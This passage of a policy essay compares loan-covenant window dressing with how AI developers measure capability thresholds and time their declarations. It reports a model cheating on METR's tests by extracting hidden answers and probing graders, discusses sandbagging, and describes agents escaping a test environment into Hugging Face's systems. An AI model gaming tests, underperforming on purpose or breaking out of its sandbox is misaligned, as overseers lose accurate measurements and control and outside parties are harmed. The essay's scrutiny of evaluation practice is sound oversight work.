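| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | Consequence | Anthropic | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Looser |
| Panel for the AGI clause, October 2025 | Who decides | Both companies | Before any declaration | Harder to trigger |
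| OpenAI's condition on autonomy, February 2026 | Consequence | OpenAI | The model was already High | Looser than the literal text |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Consequence | Anthropic | The same month as a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 | No promise to pause, but more reporting |
| Anthropic's standards for training, November 2026 | Conditions for going ahead | Anthropic | Before training began | Stricter |

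OpenAI's condition on autonomy is the worst case in this comparison. The company approved it alone, with a particular model in mind, and it removed a duty that the literal text imposed. OpenAI also published it in a report on the model rather than in a new version of the framework. Senate Bill 53 lets a developer change its framework, so OpenAI could have published the clarification before the release and let outsiders object to it. Doing so would have had little downside if the wording really was a drafting error.

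Anthropic's edit of May 2025 has the same weaknesses, except that the company made it in the policy itself and before the release. Anthropic has also adopted stricter standards without an incident forcing it to, so not all of its changes have weakened the policy. Version 3.0 is harder to classify. It removed the policy's most demanding promise, and Anthropic's stated reasons included competition as well as better reporting. Karnofsky's explanation suggests that the company was trying to avoid the consequences of a future crossing by openly changing the rule, so that it would not be tempted to avoid them quietly through its measurements.

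## Choosing how an AI capability is measured

A developer that leaves the wording of its thresholds alone still has to find out whether a model has crossed one. It has to turn a phrase about automating a researcher's job into tests, run them, and decide what the scores mean, whereas a borrower can just divide its debt by its EBITDA. The pressure Karnofsky described, to declare that models lack dangerous abilities, would affect how the developer designs the tests and interprets the results.

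A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Reaching a verdict requires six choices, each of which can make the model appear more or less capable.

| Step | Makes a crossing less likely to show | Makes it more likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Long, ambiguous tasks | Short, well-defined tasks |
| Model version | Only the finished model, which refuses some requests | The best of several versions, including some that don't refuse |
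| Elicitation | Standard tools and little time to reason | Specially built tools and a lot of time |
| Scoring rule | Average attempt; cheating counts as failure | Best attempt; cheating counts as success |
| Pass mark | Higher | Lower |
| Final judgement | The developer must have proof of a crossing | The developer must have proof that there was none |

A choice in the middle column isn't necessarily wrong. If the question is whether a model could do a job reliably, its average score is more relevant than its best one. But a developer that made all six choices that way might record only accurate numbers and still wrongly conclude that its model hadn't crossed a threshold.

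### The choices behind one verdict

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes most of these choices in detail. One threshold it covers is AI R&D-4, which a model reaches if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for Anthropic.

Nobody can watch a model do that job for a year before releasing it, so Anthropic used shorter tasks that such a researcher ought to manage, such as making code run faster. If a model fails these tasks, Anthropic can easily rule it out as very unlikely to be at the threshold, but a model that passes may be at the threshold or may only be good at short tasks. Easy tasks are the more cautious choice because models pass them sooner, and the developer can then no longer use them to rule out the threshold. A developer that wanted to keep ruling it out this way would choose week-long, ambiguous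 projects, where Anthropic's staff found Opus 4.6 weakest.

Developers also choose which version of a model to test. They save copies, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, including some "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses a question about viruses scores nothing on it, even if it could have answered correctly. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work, and Anthropic counted the highest score any of them achieved. This may slightly overstate the released model's abilities, but that is safer than understating them.

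Anthropic also ran each of its automated tests of autonomous research 30 times and in most cases reported the best result. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of 30 will be about two standard deviations above the average. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will succeed at least once in 30 attempts about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Whether reporting the best result exaggerates the danger depends on the threat. A criminal who can tell a working attack from a broken one needs only one success, but a company can't replace a researcher with a model that succeeds one time in ten.

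In one test of 45 hard software repairs, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 over several runs, just under Anthropic's pass mark of 22.5. Scoring it by its best run instead might well have put it above the mark. The result had little effect, because the test belonged to an earlier checkpoint whose requirements Anthropic had already met.

Anthropic lowered the warning threshold in a trial of biological risk. Experts with doctorates used a model to help them write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures in each protocol. Fewer failures indicate a more dangerous model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures out of 18 as an important warning. After further analysis and consultation with experts, it lowered this to 1.8, which it believed better reflected the difficulty of carrying out such a protocol in a laboratory.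 The experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds. A later model whose users averaged three failures would trigger the warning under the old threshold but not under the new one.

The length of the trial also varied. Participants averaged 8.4 critical failures in two days with Claude Opus 4, 6.6 in three days with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 in four days with Opus 4.5. Failures fell as time increased, so the older Opus 4.5 may have looked more useful than Opus 4.6 because its users had an extra day. Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions may explain some of the differences. A developer could make a model look less capable by giving participants less time.

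People make the final decision. At Anthropic, specialist teams summarised the evidence, a separate internal team criticised their report, and the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Much depends on how the decision-makers treat unclear evidence. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex showed that the same evidence can be described as "we can't rule it out" or "we have no evidence of it", and that the two descriptions can lead to opposite verdicts.

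### How much elicitation changes a score

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test, using prompts, tools and extra training. Much of it goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Developers can also set how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's published results for Opus 4.6 and one competitor show how much difference these settings make. In each row, only the setup changes.

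| Test | What changed | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that runs on AI chips | Standard scaffold, then an experimental one | 190× | 427× |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Low effort, then maximum effort | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, taken by OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex | A scaffold shared by all models, then OpenAI's own | 57.5% | 64.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Usual prompt, then a more demanding one | 80.8% | 81.4% |
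| MCP-Atlas (using outside tools) | Maximum effort, then high effort | 59.5% | 62.7% |

The first row has by far the largest gap. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. So with the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 seemed able to do slightly less than a day's work, and with the experimental one, more than a week's. Both results were well above Anthropic's pass mark of 100×, but if the mark had been 200× or 300×, the choice of scaffold would have decided whether Opus 4.6 reached it.

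A better prompt, by contrast, added only half a percentage point on SWE-bench, and on MCP-Atlas the model did worse with more effort. A developer therefore can't turn every setting up and assume it has found the limit. It has to try many combinations and stop at some point, so it can easily keep its score below the pass mark by improving the scaffold only until the score gets close. An outsider who sees only the final score can't tell how hard the developer tried, much as a researcher who estimates abnormal accruals has to guess what a firm would have reported without its managers' influence.

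Scores can also come out low by accident, as when a test marks a correct answer wrong. Anthropic found grading failures and problems with the required answer format when it had a Claude model compare results across its autonomy tests. It thinks these faults didn't affect its overall picture of Opus 4.6, since it ran so many trials and usually took the best. It also admitted that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the tests under time pressure, and warned that teams in a hurry may accept changes they don't fully understand.

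A model might also lower its own score by recognising a test and giving worse answers than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score looks the same whether the developer or the model caused it, but the remedies differ. If the developer didn't try hard enough, an outsider with better tools and more time can get a higher score from the same model. If the model is sandbagging, better tools may not help, and the developer may be as misled as everyone else. One warning sign would be much worse performance on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones that need the same skills.

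### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a score. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

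The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its early submissions to find out which tests METR would run on its final answer. METR (2026) worked out the time horizon under three scoring rules:

| How METR scored a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
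|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

If a safety framework set a threshold at 50 hours, the same answers from GPT-5.6 Sol would put it well below the threshold under the first rule and above it under the other two.

How a tester counts cheating can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester excludes the cheating attempts, the rate is 40%, based on only half the tasks. With a pass mark of 50%, the model passes only if cheating counts as success.

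METR's usual rule makes sense for judging whether a model can do software work, since an employer who asks for a working program doesn't want a stolen answer. But it probably understates what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Anthropic found some evidence of this when it tested Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which requires a model to search the web for hard-to-find facts. In one setup, the model reached 11 answers in ways Anthropic hadn't intended. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got eight right. If a threshold concerns breaking out of a developer's controls, a tester would have good reason to count finding a hole in the test environment, since that is close to the ability being measured.

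METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. By publishing all three figures, METR let readers see how much the result depended on the rule. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before it appeared. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

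### How Anthropic ruled out AI R&D-4

By February 2026, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. The model made the training code for a small language model 34 times faster, when a fourfold speedup was enough to pass. It scored 0.6124 on a set of scaled-down research projects, and Anthropic could confidently rule out the threshold only for scores below 0.6. The model still fell short on the hardest forecasting task and on the harder half of a compiler-writing test, but Anthropic concluded that it had roughly reached the levels at which a simple rule-out was no longer possible.

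Anthropic planned to stop using most of these tests. This is reasonable, because a developer learns nothing about the next, stronger model from a rule-out test that models already pass. However, Anthropic had set pass marks for these tests in advance. It now judged Opus 4.6 mainly on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 technical employees, neither of which had a pass mark set in advance.

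In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the last five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it gave a final count of 0 out of 16.

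The choice of respondents probably mattered too. Earlier surveys concentrated on the people who used Claude most, whereas this one deliberately included staff from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic explained that the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but also that people who seldom use a model can't judge it well. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, and these estimates were lower than in the earlier surveys.

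Even if all five had kept their first answers, Anthropic might have reached the same verdict. It said it would expect a model at the threshold to get many positive answers from staff across most or all of its research areas, and five out of 16 may not be "many". Anthropic had set no number in advance, so nobody can say how many would have been enough.

Anthropic called the case more tenuous than for any previous model, described the position as a "gray zone", and expected that near-future models would probably cross the threshold. It also published the original split of 11, 3 and 2, which outsiders needed in order to question the final figure of zero.

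Anthropic had little to gain from falsely ruling out a crossing, at least under the rules for this threshold. Crossing AI R&D-4 required a security standard that Opus 4.6 already had and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic wrote a Sabotage Risk Report to meet the second requirement anyway, which METR (2026) reviewed. In the covenant model, K was close to zero, because Anthropic had already taken on most of the burdens of a crossing. A declared crossing could still have brought bad publicity or awkward questions from regulators, so some motive may have remained.

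### Rechecking only the answers above the line

Anthropic's follow-up can lower the count even if everyone is honest. Suppose 16 employees answer a similar question, and that after careful thought eight would say yes and eight would say no. They fill in the form quickly, and two people in each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The mistakes cancel out, so the first count of yes answers is eight, which is correct.

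The developer now talks to the eight people who ticked yes. Six confirm their answer and two correct a mistake, so the count falls to six. The developer doesn't talk to the people who ticked no, two of whom also did so by mistake. No one has lied or put pressure on anyone, but the count is now too low, because checking only the yes answers can lower the count but never raise it.

In general, if N people answer, a share p would say yes on reflection, and a share e of each group make a mistake, the count after this kind of check is N·p·(1 − e). This is below the true N·p whenever anyone who would say yes answers no by mistake. It can still be closer to the truth than the first count, because when few people hold a view, most of the mistakes come from people who don't hold it. If only four of the 16 would really say yes, the first count is six, with three correct answers and three mistaken ones.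 The check reduces the count to three, which is closer to the true four.

Anthropic reported contacting only the five employees. It had a sensible reason to contact them, because several had given other answers that didn't fit, such as saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. But if all five had answered wrongly at first, the question confused almost a third of the staff who took the survey, which is a good reason to check the other 11 too. For example, someone who reported an enormous productivity gain and still answered "unlikely" would have been worth contacting.

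### METR's review of the survey

Later in February, Anthropic published a Risk Report under version 3.0 of its policy. The report addressed the broader question of whether Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, but it relied mainly on the same survey. The questions Anthropic had asked its staff became public in May with METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

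METR's most damaging finding was that the lowest answer on the form, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", didn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have produced a result of 0 out of 16, although 40% is far too high to rule out that a safety threshold has been crossed. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

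The wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic titled the form a survey on "ASL 4", the safety level at stake, and stated at the top that it was one of the main inputs to the decision. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the framing and the small number of respondents minor problems. It was more concerned that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work, which it had found in experiments with software developers.

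METR also classed the follow-up as a minor problem, since employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the reply as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review. METR (2026) published a summary of that review alongside an updated version, which drops the point because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

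METR also objected that AI might speed up research dramatically before it can replace a researcher entirely, a problem that no change to the survey could fix. If models did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction, progress could become dangerously fast and the answer to Anthropic's question would still be no.

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report to go on. It based its conclusion mostly on outside evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. It also helped that Anthropic had privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how Anthropic's staff used it.

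The months of public use came after the release, so Anthropic could not have relied on them in its decision. METR's review suggests that the verdict, though correct, rested on weak evidence. The review doesn't suggest that Anthropic designed the survey to get a low result, and several of Anthropic's other choices, such as taking the best score of any snapshot, made a high result more likely. METR's independence was limited because Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but Anthropic allowed it and made no redactions.

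The survey seems too weak to support Anthropic's claim in the Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was "far from" being able to do all the work of research and development in important fields by itself. The survey's lowest answer covers everything up to 50%, so it can't show that a model is far from that ability. Earlier the same month, in the system card, Anthropic had called the margin to AI R&D-4 unclear. Both statements can be true, because running research in a whole field is a bigger job than an entry-level researcher's.

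### Measuring the pace of research

METR had recommended that Anthropic also track measures that might give earlier warning, such as how much it spends on the various inputs to AI research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures from inside the company.

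In November, METR published an analysis based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had also concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. METR had much better access than it would have had with only a finished model, and Anthropic did not decide METR's conclusions. But Anthropic redacted a lot of the analysis, partly to avoid helping competitors go faster, so other researchers can't easily check it.

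A developer can also reach a different verdict depending on whether it measures a model or the company's progress. One threshold in Anthropic's policy was AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met this threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic declared that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

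## Choosing when the metric is read and when a crossing is declared

Lenders usually test a maintenance covenant on the last day of each quarter, so managers know the test dates years in advance. The firm that owes $350m has EBITDA of $96m and must keep its ratio of debt to EBITDA at or below 3.5. If part of its debt is a credit line, which it can repay and draw again, and it has $14m in the bank, it can repay $14m on 31 December and borrow the money again the following week. Its debt on the test date would then be $336m and its ratio exactly 3.5. Its average debt over the quarter would be $349.8m, for a ratio of about 3.64.

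Window dressing means making a figure look better for the day someone reads it. It costs far less than the other ways of closing this gap. In the earlier model, raising EBITDA by $4m cost the firm $4m, whereas repaying the credit line for a week saves a little interest. The main limits are how much cash the firm can spare and whether the lender will let it borrow the money again.

If the contract tests debt after subtracting cash, the firm can instead delay paying $14m of suppliers' bills until January. It then has $14m more cash on the test date, and loan contracts don't usually count ordinary unpaid bills as debt.

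EBITDA is harder to manipulate than debt because it adds up a whole year's sales and costs. Debt is a balance on a single day, so managers can change it for just that day.

Published accounts would show this firm's debt as $336m. The covenant studies described earlier mostly rely on such accounts, so they would count the firm as compliant and couldn't detect what it had done. Researchers have better evidence on banks.

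### Banks at the end of the year

Regulators keep a list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world's financial system. They score each bank on its size, complexity and similar measures, and a bank with a high enough score has to hold extra capital. The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB scores and window dressing* explains that in the United States, the extra requirement depends on the score at the end of the fourth quarter and applies for at least a year. A bank that shrinks for a few days at the end of December can therefore lower its capital requirement for at least a year.

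Banks shrink at the end of the year, but not necessarily because of the scoring rule. Their customers may trade less over the holidays, and other rules also use figures from the end of a quarter or year. Earlier studies lacked the data to connect the behaviour with a specific rule, according to *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (2024), a working paper of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. The paper uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the changes in two groups over the same period. As an invented example, if banks with a strong reason to lower their scores cut an activity by 8% in December and similar banks without that reason cut it by 4%, the method attributes the four-point difference to the scoring rule.

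In *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) measured over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that banks agree directly with customers or with each other. They attribute about half of the year-end fall in the contracts' notional value (the sum from which the parties calculate payments) to window dressing. That half is 3% to 5% of total global activity each year, so the whole fall must be roughly 6% to 10%. Treating the whole fall as window dressing would give an estimate about twice as large as theirs.

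The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, disagrees. It looked at American data from 2018 to 2023 and found no "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" for systematic window dressing by its members. "Incontrovertible" is a very high standard, and its members would bear the cost if regulators began calculating scores from daily data, as some have suggested. But Naylor and colleagues work for central banks and the Bank for International Settlements, so neither side is entirely disinterested. Both findings can be true, because one concerns about eight large American banks and the other concerns banks around the world.

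The disagreement is partly about how to separate window dressing from ordinary seasonal patterns. *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework* (Torstensson and Welz, 2023) reviews the evidence on both. The Basel Committee study addresses the problem more directly, because a holiday slowdown that affects all banks equally would drop out of its comparison. It gives good evidence that banks as a group adjust to a known date, but it covers the year end and doesn't examine borrowers who repay a loan for a week in March.

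### Keeping a credit line below the trigger

Companies with a cov-lite loan often also have a bank credit line, which the bank may protect with a springing covenant. This is a maintenance test that applies only if the borrower has drawn more than a set share of the line, often 35% or 40%, on the test date.

Suppose our firm's $350m of debt consists of a $324m cov-lite loan and $26m drawn from a $50m credit line. The bank tests the ratio only if the firm has drawn more than 40% of the line, or $20m. The firm would have to repay $14m to pass the test, but only $6m to avoid it. Repaying $6m would reduce its debt to $344m and its ratio to about 3.58, which is still over the limit, but the bank would have no right to test it.

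The firm could have drawn the full $50m in November without consequence, as long as it brought the balance down to $20m by 31 December. But a firm that needs the money can't easily repay it by that date, so the covenant applies when the bank is most exposed. That is why a bank might accept such a narrow test.

None of the covenant studies described earlier measures how many borrowers keep their draws just below the trigger, and a low balance in December can have an ordinary cause. A toy shop may borrow in September to buy stock and repay the money from its Christmas sales. Researchers could look for deliberate avoidance by comparing firms that would fail the ratio test with firms that would pass it easily. Only the first group has a reason to avoid the test, so if both groups clustered just below 40%, something else would have to explain it. Researchers would also need mid-quarter balances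 to see whether the firms that would fail borrowed the money back afterwards.

### Adding money after the period has ended

An equity cure lets a firm's owners put money into it after a quarter has ended and count the money as though it had arrived during the quarter. Loans to companies owned by private equity funds often include one. The deadline for putting the money in is typically a few weeks after the firm's accounts are due.

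Many contracts count new money from the owners as EBITDA. If the firm closes the year with $96m, its owners can pay in $4m in February to bring December's EBITDA up to $100m. If the contract instead requires the owners to pay down debt, they have to put in $14m. EBITDA in a covenant is usually the total for the last four quarters, so $4m counted in the December quarter is also included in the March, June and September totals.

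An equity cure also removes the uncertainty about the final figure. In the earlier example, a firm that couldn't predict that figure precisely aimed for $100.9m and still violated the limit about one time in five. With a cure, the owners can wait until the accounts are finished and then pay the exact shortfall. A cluster of firms exactly at the limit might therefore reflect decisions their owners made weeks after the test date.

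Unlike a lower bad-debt provision, the $4m gives the firm new cash, which benefits the lender. The owners' willingness to pay it also suggests they think the business is worth saving. But if the firm uses the $4m to repay debt, its debt is still about 3.6 times what it actually earned, and the lender has lost the right to intervene. Contracts therefore commonly restrict how often owners may use a cure.

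### When AI developers have to test and report

A borrower can get under the limit for the test date and go back over it the next day. An AI developer can't do quite the same, because a model doesn't become less capable for a test and then recover. But the developer can postpone the test or take its time deciding what the results mean. Putting off that decision is more like a weak bank delaying the write-off of its bad loans.

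The time a model can spend over a threshold without anyone knowing depends on the testing schedule. If a developer tests every six months and the model crosses at a random moment in between, three months will pass on average before the next test. A developer that expects a crossing in February could test in January, get an accurate negative result and not have to test again until July.

Some of the current rules set an interval, and others depend on an event such as a release:

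| Rule | When the duty arises | What can happen before then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Before a release, before deploying an agent that substantially advances the frontier, or at a checkpoint OpenAI selects | Training and smaller-scale research use |
| OpenAI's review stages, November 2026 | Before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers | Training and testing inside a stage |
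| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | Smaller or more recent improvements |
| EU compute threshold | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it | Training can continue |
| California's Senate Bill 53, new models | By the day of release | All development and internal use |
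| Senate Bill 53, serious safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The developer can investigate first |

The European notice is the hardest to delay. A model's training compute only goes up, and the developer can calculate it before a large run begins, so the developer often knows in advance that the model will cross the threshold. Nobody can work out a model's hacking ability from the training plan. California also makes large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. These summaries cover models the public never sees, but the state learns only what the developer has concluded so far.

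OpenAI set pass marks for its automated tests in advance, which limits how far it can adjust them after seeing the results. However, passing them doesn't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. The company's Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence as a whole, and may decide that the model has crossed or ask for more research. The framework's sections on testing set no deadline for this decision. A request for more research is often sensible, but it also gives the company more time before the duties begin.

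The timing of the declaration matters more at Critical than at High. OpenAI may continue developing a High model before its safeguards against misuse are ready, as long as they are in place by release and the model is protected against theft in the meantime. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards and security standards. A late finding of High need not change much if the model is still months from release, but a late finding of Critical means that development continued when the rule required a halt.

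In May, OpenAI (2026) said that its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for its legal duties, covers model reports and incident responses, while its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore still decides for itself whether a model is Critical.

### From the July incident to the September designation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had classed as High, and a more capable unreleased model.

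On 25 July, Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the models had already met the Critical criteria. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the unreleased model looked very much like it had, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework supported the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about it.

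Under the framework, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Johnston himself pointed out that the flaws used in July might not have covered every level of severity, and that the most serious kind might give an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

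His doubt applies only to the first route. The experts have a better case under the second, which doesn't mention severity, and OpenAI itself said the incident showed that advanced models could exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems". It's still debatable whether the systems involved counted as well protected, and whether a model pursuing the answers to a test has received only a general goal. The incident gave OpenAI strong reason to carry out a formal assessment promptly, but it didn't settle the classification.

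OpenAI said on 28 July that its safety committees would review the matter under the framework once the investigation was complete. It called the unreleased model an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release, and said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the July incident. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training.

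On 18 August, OpenAI described further pauses. Immediately after the July incident, it had stopped running its leading models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access, though it fairly soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code. It had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned training run and many other jobs involving Astra were still on hold. The company said the new security work had caused great cost and delay to its research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the break-in.

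The large run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra Critical, the first model it had designated at that level, and said its safeguards were good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release.

The designation had drawbacks for customers. OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. It also warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

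### Whether OpenAI delayed

OpenAI could have delayed testing Astra, reaching a conclusion or announcing it. By its own account, it announced its first conclusion within a day. It took another 25 days to move from being unable to rule out Critical to declaring it.

OpenAI gathered new evidence in that time. Astra had a perfect score on one public test of hacking skill, but the model might have seen the problems during training. The company was worried about this, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. These results match the definition of Critical much more closely than a high score on a public test does, so gathering them is a plausible reason for the wait.

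Before the designation, the company also paused work until it complied with the new safeguards and required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them as coding agents, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A developer that was only trying to postpone the consequences would have had little reason to announce its doubts on 7 August and begin accepting these significant burdens.

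In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. It handled doubt about Astra differently in August, when it imposed many new safeguards and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls but withheld the Critical label. If it had declared Astra Critical on 7 August, the framework's wording would have required it to halt all further development until it had specified suitable standards. By 1 September it had specified them, so declaring the model Critical didn't require a new halt, and the largest run had already been going for four days.

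Under the framework, OpenAI should start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross, even before a formal decision. A company doing this in good faith would produce much the same sequence of dates as one that avoided the halt by preparing the safeguards, restarting the training and only then declaring the crossing. The public statements don't show whether the 7 August controls already met a Critical standard, in which case a full halt would have been unnecessary from the start.

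They also do not establish when Astra first became capable enough to cross the threshold. OpenAI mentioned tests from "the past few days" but did not publish a dated list of earlier versions and their scores. OpenAI declared the crossing late, perhaps without knowing it, if a version from June would have passed the same tests, but promptly if the ability appeared only in the last weeks of training.

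The July prototype is the harder case for OpenAI. The company never planned to release it, so it would never have had the usual pre-release test. Constantin, summarizing chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the prototype because it had underestimated what the model could do. That is an innocent explanation for not declaring it Critical before the incident, but it doesn't explain the silence afterwards. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but it didn't name the prototype. The later designation of Astra doesn't answer Calvin's question either, because Astra is a different model.

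Because OpenAI had already deactivated the prototype, it had less to gain by withholding a verdict on it. It may still have wanted to avoid admitting that it had developed a Critical model without the safeguards its framework required. There may also have been confusion about who was responsible. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

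By November, OpenAI required a model to pass a safety review before employees could use it for practical work. OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. The review would cover some models that the company never intends to sell, but OpenAI would still decide when to test a prototype that stays in the research stage.

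## Contract and rule terms that make avoidance harder

*Debt contracts in the presence of performance manipulation* (Guttman and Marinovic, 2018) presents a model in which a lender that suspects borrowers of managing their ratios can make the problem worse by setting a stricter limit.

### Why a tighter limit can bring more manipulation

A firm borrows money for a project and promises to repay D. The project will produce between zero and h in cash, with every amount equally likely. Before the project ends, the manager privately receives a forecast, which is exactly right with probability ρ and pure noise otherwise. The manager then reports a forecast to the lender, and each dollar of exaggeration costs m.

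If the report is below the covenant z, the lender takes control, closes the project and recovers part of its money, and the manager gets nothing. Otherwise the project continues, and the lender receives D, or all the cash if there is less than D. The manager keeps the rest.

As in the earlier covenant example, the manager closes a small gap and accepts the loss of control if the gap is large. The forecast that divides the two cases is

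τ = z − (1 − ρ)(h − D)²/(2mh).

Every manager with a forecast between τ and z reports exactly z, so reports bunch at z. If the lender raises z by $1m and nothing else changes, τ also rises by $1m. The range of forecasts that managers exaggerate moves up but stays the same width, so just as many managers exaggerate, though not exactly the same ones.

But D will change too, because a lender that can close more bad projects will accept a smaller repayment. That leaves more for the manager if the project continues, so the manager will pay for a bigger lie to keep it going.

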